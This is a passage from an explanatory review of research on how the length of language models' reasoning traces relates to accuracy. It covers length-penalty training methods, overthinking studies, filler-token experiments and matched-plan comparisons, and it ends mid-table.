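The stepwise method, SWAP, divides the trace into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk, it measures the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Chunks that raise this value count as useful and get less of the penalty. Suppose a trace has three chunks totaling 1,050 tokens, and the median correct trace has 700. The trace is 50% longer than the median, so its total penalty is 0.5. If the first two chunks leave the log probability unchanged and the last raises it by 1, then at one setting of the method, the first two get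 a penalty of 0.21 each and the last gets 0.08.

### How much length and accuracy change

The table compares each method with the model it started from. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, except for LC-R1, where they are relative to the original score. The table does not rank the methods, because the models and tests differ between rows.

| Method | Model | Tests | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
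| LEASH | R1-distilled 1.5B | Four mathematics competitions | −63% | +0.8 |
| LEASH, 12,000-token target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | The same four | −26% | −1.0 |
| LEASH, 8,000-token target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | The same four | −38% | −5.5 |
| LC-R1 | R1-distilled 1.5B | Mathematics, science and code | −52% | −2.1% |
| LC-R1 | R1-distilled 7B | Mathematics, science and code | −46% | −1.8% |
| Lazy penalty | Not stated in the abstract | Logic | −40% | +14 |
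| Lazy penalty | Not stated in the abstract | Mathematics | −33% | About the same |
| Stepwise penalty | R1-distilled 1.5B | Five mathematics tests | −64% | +5.7 |
| Stepwise penalty | R1-distilled 7B | Five mathematics tests | −51% | +2.6 |
| Mastered problems only, early stop | MiMo-7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | −19% | −0.3 |
| Mastered problems only, late stop | MiMo-7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | −38% | −2.7 |

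The length figures for the lazy penalty are averages over all training steps, so they measure how much less the model writes during training. The finished model's traces could be shorter or longer than this average.

Much of the accuracy gain in the table comes from the extra training rather than from brevity. When Li and colleagues ran their stepwise method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model without any length penalty, accuracy still rose by 4.8 of the 5.7 points, and traces still became 41% shorter. The distilled models had only imitated R1's traces, so they had a lot to gain from reinforcement learning of any kind. LEASH's results fit this explanation. Its headline 60% cut came only from the weaker model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which scored more than twice as high to begin with, lost accuracy at both targets.

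*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with strong models. After training, seven Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 30 billion parameters produced traces on AIME 2025 that were 15% to 47% shorter, with no loss of average accuracy. The strongest model improved from 84.2% to 86.3% with about 15% fewer tokens. The number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell for three of the seven models, though only by one or two out of 30. Those models may have become more consistent on problems they could already solve while losing a few that they used to solve occasionally.

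The savings may not last if training continues. After Li, Duo and colleagues shortened MiMo-7B's traces by 16%, they trained it for accuracy again. It gained about a point, but its traces grew back to 97% of their original length. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that went through two rounds of shortening and retraining also gained about a point, and its traces ended up only 3% shorter. These experiments produced large cuts with a small loss of accuracy, but did not produce a large cut together with a gain on AIME.

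Li, Duo and colleagues penalised length only on mathematics, but MiMo-7B also wrote 32% less on programming problems and scored 3.7 points higher on them. About 18% of its programs had previously run past the length limit and now fitted, so this kind of gain depends on the limit as much as on the reasoning.

### When a penalty gets in the way of learning

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) presents a mathematical argument that a fixed penalty always costs accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises with length until it levels off, and the reward is

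accuracy − λ × length.

This reward is highest at the length where an extra token adds exactly λ to accuracy. Accuracy is still rising at that point, so the model stops too early. However, Arora and Zanette prove that rewarding shorter responses need not reduce accuracy if the model can learn to give any response with certainty and every problem has at least one correct response. Any correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one, so such a model can always give the shortest correct response.

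Both arguments are valid, and which one applies depends on whether the model can reliably write a short, correct trace. A model that can't will make more mistakes when it writes less, even if it sometimes gets a short trace right. This is most likely when the model is still learning to reason.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found this pattern when they tested several penalties, including Arora and Zanette's, on two small models. Stronger penalties consistently lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. The R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a moderate penalty. The researchers suggest that the base model needed long, exploratory traces to discover how to reason, while the distilled model had already learned this from R1. The difficulty of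 the problems also seems to matter. In further experiments with the finished version of Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, rose from 27.4% to 35.6% as traces got longer, with no sign of levelling off.

Hard training problems can make the damage much worse. When Wu and colleagues trained a model only on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, its traces collapsed in length and its accuracy fell on several tests. Correct attempts were so rare that the model learned mainly to keep its traces short. Training on easier problems was stable and worked about as well on AIME as training on the full set. These findings support waiting until accuracy is rising before penalising length, as the lazy penalty does, or penalising length only on problems the model has mastered. *Not All Tokens Matter* goes further and proposes rewarding length early in training,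 then penalising it later.

But easy problems can also lead a model to cut too much. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's traces far more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The training problems came from GSM8K, and the larger model could still solve them after losing 90% of its reasoning. Training therefore did little to preserve habits that harder problems might need.

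Researchers disagree about whether the length penalty needs to be complex. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the simplest kind, a fixed cutoff, and shortened outputs by more than 70% with higher accuracy than earlier methods. They attribute earlier losses in accuracy to poorly tuned training. But when Li, Duo and colleagues cut off traces at a target length, even on problems the model had mastered, training became unstable and the model filled its outputs with meaningless repetition. The two groups trained different models and implemented the cutoff differently, so a simple cutoff can work, but whether it does seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training.

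### What a shortened trace leaves out

A penalty on the whole trace does not specify what the model should drop, so researchers have to look at the traces to find out what it dropped. For LEASH, Li and colleagues counted certain words in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME problems as the average length fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. The last two columns divide these counts by length.

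| Kind of word | Count before | Count after | Per 1,000 tokens before | Per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising, such as "so" and "therefore" | 63.5 | about 26 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Rechecking, such as "wait" and "double-check" | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Planning, such as "first" and "step" | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model mostly dropped redundant summaries and checks while keeping the essential structure, but their counts don't show this very clearly. Checks fell only in proportion to the length of the trace, and planning words fell the most, by 70%. The shorter traces look more like scaled-down versions of the long ones with less explicit planning, which could make them harder to inspect. However, words like "so" and "first" have many uses, so the counts are only a rough guide to what the model was doing.

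LC-R1's effect is easier to identify. The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning that came before the first correct answer rose from 59% to 97%, so the model had almost stopped checking answers that were already right. Skipping these checks reduces the number of steps without necessarily making any step larger or less wordy. LC-R1 also lowered accuracy, even on easy problems, from 91.6% to 88.1% on GSM8K.

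The stepwise penalty comes closer to separating useful text from padding, but its chunks don't correspond to steps in the problem. A 350-token chunk might hold one wordy step or a dozen terse ones, and all four of the baker's traces would fit in one. To penalise only verbosity, a reward would have to compare traces with the same steps, which Wang and Reid's graphs can identify in arithmetic.

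## Are longer traces more often correct?

Across many problems, a model's longer traces are usually less likely to be correct. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models attempt thousands of mathematics problems ten times each. The models were DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and DeepScaleR, which is the same size but has had more reinforcement learning.

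| Model | Problems | Average tokens, correct | Average tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, traces for wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as traces for right answers. But models tend to write more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so longer traces could end in wrong answers more often even if the extra reasoning always helped.

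### Easy and hard problems

The invented figures below show how this can happen. A model makes 100 attempts at easy problems and 100 at hard ones, and a researcher sorts the traces into short and long.

| Problems | Short traces correct | Long traces correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

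Long traces are correct more often than short ones on both the easy and the hard problems. Over all the problems together, they are correct much less often, because 80 of the 100 long traces come from hard problems. The bottom row alone therefore doesn't show that the model should write less.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that models write more on harder problems, even within a single collection such as MATH-500. Su and colleagues found the same pattern among problems that a model always got right. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH problems that both it and the distilled model solved ten times out of ten, and 2,833 on those that it always solved but the distilled model sometimes missed.

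### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for problem difficulty. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had R1 attempt each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 fifty times and sorted the attempts at each problem into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. Average accuracy over all 30 problems followed the same pattern when the researchers rescaled the lengths so that each problem's shortest trace counted as 0 and its longest as 1.

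They found a similar pattern when R1 multiplied numbers of seven to eleven digits. It was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than twelve, however much it wrote.

Correct traces were also shorter on average than wrong ones on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GSM8K. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers collected only one trace per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K, so the gap could exist because harder problems lead to both longer traces and more errors. In a later version of the paper, they repeated the AIME analysis with Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, and accuracy again rose and then fell as traces got longer. Since gpt-oss-120b produces terse traces, the pattern isn't limited to verbose models.

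Marjanović and colleagues caution that these results are not an argument against long reasoning. The peak comes at a different length for each problem, and a hard problem may have no short solution the model can find. Yuyang Wu and colleagues derived a similar peak from a mathematical model of how many steps to divide a problem into.

Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten attempts from shortest to longest. On MATH, DeepScaleR was most accurate on its shortest attempts and the distilled model on its second-shortest. On GSM8K, DeepScaleR was most accurate on its second-shortest attempts and the distilled model on its fourth-shortest. However, the researchers stopped every attempt at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong attempts at MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit before giving an answer. The limit, rather than bad reasoning, may explain some of the drop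 in accuracy among the longest attempts.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) compares the lengths of right and wrong attempts, using only problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others. The wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter one.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues tested more models on a wider range of questions. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, using 300 competition problems and 198 science questions. They compared each trace's length with the model's average for that question, so a trace of 12,000 characters counted as long if the model averaged 8,000 and short if it averaged 15,000. Most of the models were more accurate when they wrote less than usual. The effect was clearest on hard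 mathematics problems. On easier ones, some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

So difficulty does not explain the whole pattern. But even on the same problem, errors may lengthen traces rather than length causing errors. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two ways a long trace can fail. A model may choose an approach that cannot work and keep trying until it gives up, so the failing attempt makes the trace long. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it during a check and settle on another, so the extra reasoning causes the error. One way to separate length from these failures is to compare traces that follow the same plan and differ only in wording, as Wang and Reid did.

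Feng and colleagues edited traces to test whether failed attempts cause later errors. They took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b and located the failed branches, which are approaches the model tried and abandoned. They cut each trace off just after a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

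| Model | Branch | Correct with branch | Correct with summary | Correct with branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | First failed | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| R1 | Last failed | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First failed | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last failed | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Failed branches made the right answer less likely even after the model had abandoned them. In three of the four rows, replacing the branch with a summary gave most of the benefit of deleting it, so much of the harm seems to come from the detailed text. But the summary barely helped with gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch, where just mentioning the bad idea may have been enough to mislead the model.

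### Traces that find the right answer and lose it

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) counted how often models reach the right answer and then abandon it in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut each trace at every line break and added a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying it had suddenly found the answer. This made the model commit to an answer at each cut. They called it harmful overthinking when a trace gave the right answer at some cut but a wrong one at the end. If the final answer was still right, they called the extra text verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens.

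The table gives their results on two text-based tests. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and Intern-S1 is an open model designed for science.

| Model | Test | Correct with no trace | Correct with full trace | Correct at "optimal length" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Intern-S1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
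| Intern-S1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The full traces helped a great deal, more than doubling Qwen3's accuracy on AIME 2025. "Optimal length" means stopping each trace the first time it yields the right answer, so a trace counts as correct if the answer was right at any point where the trace was cut. The gap between the last two columns is the rate of harmful overthinking. This rate was 33.3% for both models on AIME 2025, but the figure is rough because the test has only 30 problems. For five models that answer questions about images, the rate averaged about 10%.

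These scores are an upper bound, because a deployed system can't stop at the optimal length without knowing the right answer. Suppose a trace on the baker's problem gives 96, 84, 84 and 96 when cut at four successive points. Someone who knows that the answer is 84 would stop as soon as it appears. A system that doesn't know could stop when two answers in a row agree. That rule gives 84 here, but it would wrongly give 96 on a trace that gave 96, 96, 84 and 84.

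Caldarella and colleagues tried a similar rule on the image models. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The rule achieved none of the potential gain in accuracy, presumably because it also stopped some traces before the model could correct a wrong answer.

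The upper bound may also include lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was less common on those (11%) than on questions without options (24%). This suggests luck isn't the main explanation. But the questions without options may have been harder, which would leave more wrong final answers to count.

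The researchers also had another model classify the errors in 4,842 traces in which the image models reached a right answer and then abandoned it. Most of the errors were misreadings of the image or logical mistakes, and few were calculation errors. In one example, a model correctly answered 6 to a question about bricks in a picture, then misread the right-hand side and changed its answer to 5.

### Making models reason for longer

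Researchers can test the effect of length more directly by making a model reason for longer on the same questions. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this with three small models distilled from R1. They used budget forcing, which adds "Wait" whenever a model tries to stop. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The pattern was similar across GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

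They attribute both the rise and the fall to the growing variety in the model's answers. They illustrate this with answers that lie along a line, where the model's answers form a bell curve around a point at distance *d* from the best answer. The reward also falls off in a bell curve around the best answer. If *s* is the sum of the two curves' variances, which measure how spread out they are, the average reward is proportional to

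(1/√*s*) · exp(−*d*²/2*s*).

This value is highest when *s* = *d*². With *d* = 3, it is about 0.01 at *s* = 1, 0.20 at *s* = 9 and 0.10 at *s* = 100. A model whose usual answer is wrong can therefore gain from more variety, because some of its answers land near the right one, but with too much variety fewer of them do. The analogy is loose, since a competition answer gets no credit for being close.

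Reasoning of normal length seems instead to make wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The scattering that Ghosal and colleagues describe may therefore appear only when software makes a model continue well past the point where it would have stopped.

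Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one method, they used prompts and budgets to ask for more or less reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Setting the budget gives better evidence of whether length causes errors, because a model that chooses its own length may write more when an attempt is already going wrong.

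In their simplest task, the researchers tell the model that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, include up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and ask how many fruits it has, which is always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% with longer traces, including when the researchers set the reasoning budget. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, it dropped to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and larger budgets made it more accurate on the Python version. R1's accuracy with five mathematical distractions fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but larger budgets did not have this effect. R1 may therefore have written more because it was already having trouble with the question.

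The traces suggest that the models tried to use everything in the prompt. Something similar happened when Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with more reasoning the model gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' grades largely fixed this.

Gema and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles in which people and their attributes have to fit a grid. Longer responses were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 when the models chose how long to reason. The results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4, for instance, first improved with a larger budget, then got worse and then recovered. On ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, more reasoning did not reduce accuracy. Longer reasoning can therefore cause errors, but the researchers had to design questions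 that brought this out.

### Do newer models still get worse?

Several studies ran newer models on the same questions at different levels of reasoning effort. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tests whether models can solve mazes. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) covers words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "this" or "here". *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence.

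| Model | Task | Effort levels | Result at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mazes solved | None, low, medium | 12, 85, 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mazes solved | None, low, medium | 15, 92, 96 |
| Claude Sonnet | Mazes solved | None, low | 6, 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Ambiguous words | None, extra high | 15.6%, 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Word meanings | Low, medium, high | 94.6%, 94.4%, 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Word meanings | Low, medium, high, extra high | 93.7%, 93.6%, 94.2%, 94.6% |

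Most of the gain comes from turning reasoning on, and higher levels add little. Some models get slightly worse at their highest level. On the ambiguous words, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at maximum effort than at high effort, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse at high than at low. These drops are small, since each model's scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all its levels. Claude Sonnet's drop on mazes was also only four puzzles, on a task it could hardly do anyway.

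More reasoning effort can also help a model solve longer problems without making it fully reliable. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains up to a length of 1,024. At a length of 2,048, its accuracy with high effort was 94% on the original wording but 65% on an equivalent version of the same problems.

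None of these tests repeats the counting questions with distractions, so we don't know whether newer models share that weakness. But given these results, longer reasoning seems unlikely to reduce accuracy in general at the effort levels providers offer. Ghosal and colleagues found their steep fall in small models that had to continue for thousands of tokens after they would otherwise have stopped.

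### Length as a warning sign

A long trace can be a useful warning of an error even if its length doesn't cause the error. In the invented table of easy and hard problems, 57 of the 81 wrong answers have long traces. Someone who checked only the answers with long traces would check half of all answers and catch 70% of the errors.

Researchers often measure how well trace length signals a wrong answer by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Althoubi reports that Devic and colleagues found scores of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for models without reasoning training. In Althoubi's own tests of eight open models, length scored as high as 0.965 on one benchmark, for a model without reasoning training. On open-ended mathematics, length worked about equally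 well whether Qwen3's reasoning mode was on or off. Althoubi therefore attributes the differences to the format of the questions rather than to training.

These scores describe large numbers of answers, but length is a poor guide to whether any single answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap heavily. Typical lengths also differ between models, so it makes sense to compare a trace's length with the same model's usual length on similar questions.

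Length can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. In one *U-Space* experiment, the researchers asked what colour snow is and filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of irrelevant counting. The answer stayed the same, but an alarm based on length alone would go off.

Training for brevity can also make length a weaker warning of error. Su and colleagues trained their two models to prefer the shorter of two responses, regardless of whether either was correct. Outputs shrank by about 30% to 60% with no large loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, wrong responses shrank much more than correct ones, which narrowed the gap in length between them.

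A short trace does not guarantee a right answer either. Su and colleagues found that trace lengths varied widely on problems that a model always got wrong. The distilled model averaged 7,387 tokens on MATH problems that it never solved but DeepScaleR sometimes did. It averaged only 6,500 tokens on problems that neither model ever solved, which were presumably harder.

Length predicts correctness better among traces for the same problem, because difficulty doesn't vary. Feng and colleagues generated 64 traces for each AIME 2025 problem and picked the shortest. For most models, this gave more right answers than picking one at random, though not for gpt-oss-120b. Picking the trace with the smallest share of abandoned steps worked better and helped every model they tested.

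## Do extra words help when the reasoning is the same?

Comparing a model's long and short traces doesn't show whether extra words alone help, because the long traces may also contain smaller steps, more checks or a second approach. The early experiments did not separate these effects either.

### Longer worked examples

In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 lengthen the worked examples in a prompt by adding steps that repeated the question, explained individual words, summed up progress, set up an equation or checked the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 78.8% on GSM8K, and from 65.3% to 70.3% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. Its accuracy fell slightly on two of the eight tests. When GPT-4 instead shortened the examples by merging sentences, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped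 to about the level it reached with no examples.

Jin and colleagues concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than whether it is correct, partly because arithmetic examples containing an error worked almost as well as correct ones. But in the example they print, the incorrect "10 + 8 = 48" comes just before a correct "10 + 38 = 48", so a model could easily ignore the error.

The experiment also left a lot uncontrolled. Some added steps, such as checking an answer or setting up an equation, add reasoning as well as words. Longer examples can also change a model's own trace in many ways, including its plan. The headline scores use whichever number of added steps worked best on each test, which favors the longer prompts.

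### Dots in place of reasoning

Another approach is to replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny model of 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short row of digits, and only the last digit of each sum counted. With 12 items, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing. When a row of dots came before the answer, it was right 100% of the time. The dots carried no information, so the benefit must have come from the extra computation.

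The model could do this only after special training. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written working in which each sum could be calculated independently. A model trained only on dots did no better than one that answered immediately. Models also generally failed to use the dots when steps in the written working depended on earlier ones, as the baker's do. Pfau and colleagues showed that a Transformer can learn to use meaningless tokens to compute, but not that ordinary models do so when they write a trace. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler at the time.

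Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, had already tried a similar idea on ordinary language tasks. They gave a 1-billion-parameter model a "pause" token that delayed its answer. When the token was included throughout training, the model improved on eight of nine tasks, though its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the token appeared only in the last stage of training, the results were mixed and accuracy on GSM8K fell.

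Filler also has a theoretical limit. A dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so unlike a written number, it can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. It lets the model do more calculations side by side but not a longer series of them. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) prove that simplified Transformers can compute more functions with pause tokens than without, and attribute the gain to parallel width rather than serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) identifies the limit as a class of highly parallel problems called TC⁰. With a long enough written trace, a model can solve problems beyond that class, such as whether a path connects two points in a network.

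### Short and long traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid used two methods that came closer to isolating verbosity. In the first, they had 25 models answer the same questions many times. Without editing the traces, they paired short ones with others from the same model that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long.

A judge model, Qwen3-Next-80B, read both traces with the numbers hidden and decided whether the plans matched. On GSM8K, a program first checked that the two traces used the same kinds of operations, linked in the same way. That check doesn't work on the more symbolic problems in MATH-500, so the judge alone decided whether those plans matched. Wang and Reid therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the judging on 6,065 pairs.

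They then subtracted the accuracy of the short traces from that of the long ones. Suppose there are 100 pairs. Both traces are right in 80 and both are wrong in 10. Only the long trace is right in 6, and only the short one in 4. The difference is

(6 − 4) / 100 = +0.02,

or 2 percentage points. Only the pairs with different outcomes can raise or lower this figure from zero, so Opus judged all of those and just a sample of the rest. The table gives the results on MATH-500 in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

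| Models | Long minus short, Qwen judge | Long minus short, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-distilled models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

When plans were matched, length made almost no difference to accuracy for the independently trained reasoning models, including Qwen3, Magistral and gpt-oss (−0.005, or half a percentage point). Without matched plans, Qwen3-4B's longer traces had looked clearly worse, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from what the model was attempting in its long traces rather than from the number of tokens.

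DeepSeek's distilled models were the exception, with a difference of +0.019. Length did not help models that other groups trained from the same starting point on the same teacher's traces, so the effect seems specific to the weights DeepSeek released. It is also small, and it was not statistically significant for two of the five models. But many studies of trace length use these models, so their results may not carry over to other models.

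On GSM8K, where Wang and Reid tested about 13 models, longer traces also helped some models without reasoning training. Mistral 7B's long traces were 7.9 points more accurate. On MATH-500, though, the effect of length on such models changed from slightly positive to negative when Claude replaced Qwen as the judge, so it is hard to generalize about them.

Wang and Reid had a model label the function of the surplus text in the long traces without knowing which trace had the right answer. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the long trace was right than when the short one was. In the R1-distilled models, checking a result and testing an answer by substituting it back into the problem were both more common when the long trace was right. Checking was also more common in other reasoning models when the long trace was right, although their long traces were no better overall than their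 short ones.

Checking an answer may also add little accuracy for the tokens it uses. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what models write after they first reach an answer. This text took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%.

The labels also show a limit of this experiment. A long trace can follow the same plan as a short one but add a check, so the two don't contain exactly the same reasoning. The pairs hold the approach constant, but completeness and the number of steps can still vary.

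### The same calculation in few words and many

In their second experiment, Wang and Reid kept the calculation fixed and changed only the wording. They took traces from four models and produced terse and wordy versions of each. Sometimes the model rewrote its own trace, and sometimes Qwen3-32B did it. They then hid the numbers in the rewritten trace, showed it to the model along with the question, and had the model complete the sentence "The answer is". With its numbers hidden, the baker's terse trace would look like this:

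# × # = #. # − # = #. # × # = #.

The wordy version would begin "The baker starts with # trays of # rolls, which makes # rolls altogether." The model can still work out the answer from the numbers in the question, but it can't copy the answer from the trace.

Two validators checked whether each rewrite preserved the reasoning. One was a program that used the graph of calculations and a few other features, including length. It could handle only arithmetic and some algebra. The other, the Qwen judge, could handle every test. The table shows how many percentage points the wordy version gained over the terse one on five of the eight tests.

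| Test | Validator | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Program | +6.9 | +5.3 | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| GSM8K | Judge | +2.7 | +1.4 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | Program | +3.9 | +8.8 | +7.8 | +1.7 |
| MATH-500 | Judge | +6.9 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Letter concatenation | Judge | +27.6 | +3.0 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Coin flips | Judge | +2.6 | −2.1 | −20.6 | +16.4 |
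| StrategyQA | Judge | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.3 | +5.7 |

With the judge as validator, the wordy version typically gained 1 to 4 points and did better in 20 of the 32 combinations of eight tests and four models. It did better in 25 of the 32 according to at least one validator, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because many combinations had two validators and so two chances to favor the wordy version. If wording made no difference, chance alone would produce roughly 16 to 21 such results.

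The largest effects came from tests without ordinary arithmetic. In letter concatenation, the model has to join the last letters of several words, and wordy traces helped all four models, OLMo by far the most. In the coin problems, the model has to track whether a coin is heads up after several people do or don't flip it. Wordy traces helped Qwen3-32B by 16.4 points on these problems and hurt Qwen3-30B by 20.6. A general benefit from extra words seems unlikely to explain both results. Results on StrategyQA were also split, with two models gaining and two losing.

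The validators also differed systematically in which rewrites they accepted. On GSM8K, the program accepted 28.8% of Qwen3-32B's terse rewrites but only 12.9% of its wordy ones. The judge tended to accept wordy rewrites more readily. The estimated gains were three to four times as large with the program as with the judge, perhaps because the few wordy rewrites that the program accepted were unusually clear. In five combinations, there was a gain with the program but none, or a loss, with the judge. When Wang and Reid used only rewrites that both accepted, the effects shrank by about half. Some of the clearest gains remained, including one of 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

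The gain also depended on which model wrote the wordy rewrites. On GSM8K, OLMo gained 0.6 points from its own and 4.1 from Qwen3-32B's. Wang and Reid take this as evidence that the quality of the prose matters. However, Qwen3-32B's wordy rewrites were also typically 17% to 45% longer than the models' own, so the comparison doesn't fully separate quality from length.

Three of the four models tested in this experiment are Qwen models, as are the shared rewriter and the judge. For the three tests without arithmetic, Wang and Reid repeated the judging with Yi-1.5-9B, a model from another family. Its judgments of individual rewrites often differed from the Qwen judge's, but the direction of the effect stayed the same in every comparison. The experiment with matched plans covers many more families, so its main result depends less on Qwen.

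Hiding the numbers probably exaggerates the benefit of wordiness. Without them, the baker's terse trace is little more than a row of symbols, while the wordy one still says that the baker drops some rolls and sells the rest. When Wang and Reid hid numbers more aggressively in a further test, the gain from wordy traces grew to a median of 3.24 times its earlier size. For Qwen3-4B on one set of word problems, the gain rose from 0.5 points to 22.6. They interpret this as a sign that models use the relationships described in the prose, and they treat the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of the effect in ordinary use. It is good evidence that the prose carries usable content, but with the numbers hidden this aggressively, the two versions no longer contain the same information.

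### Padding a terse trace

A separate experiment left the numbers visible and tested whether any extra text would improve accuracy. Wang and Reid started from correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen3-32B write them out at several lengths. They cut each trace off before its last step, so the model had to finish the problem. They also padded the terse traces, which averaged 19 words, with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padded traces averaged about 119 words, and the wordier version closest in length averaged about 139. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to the terse trace.

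| Model | Terse trace with padding | Wordier trace |
|---|---|---|
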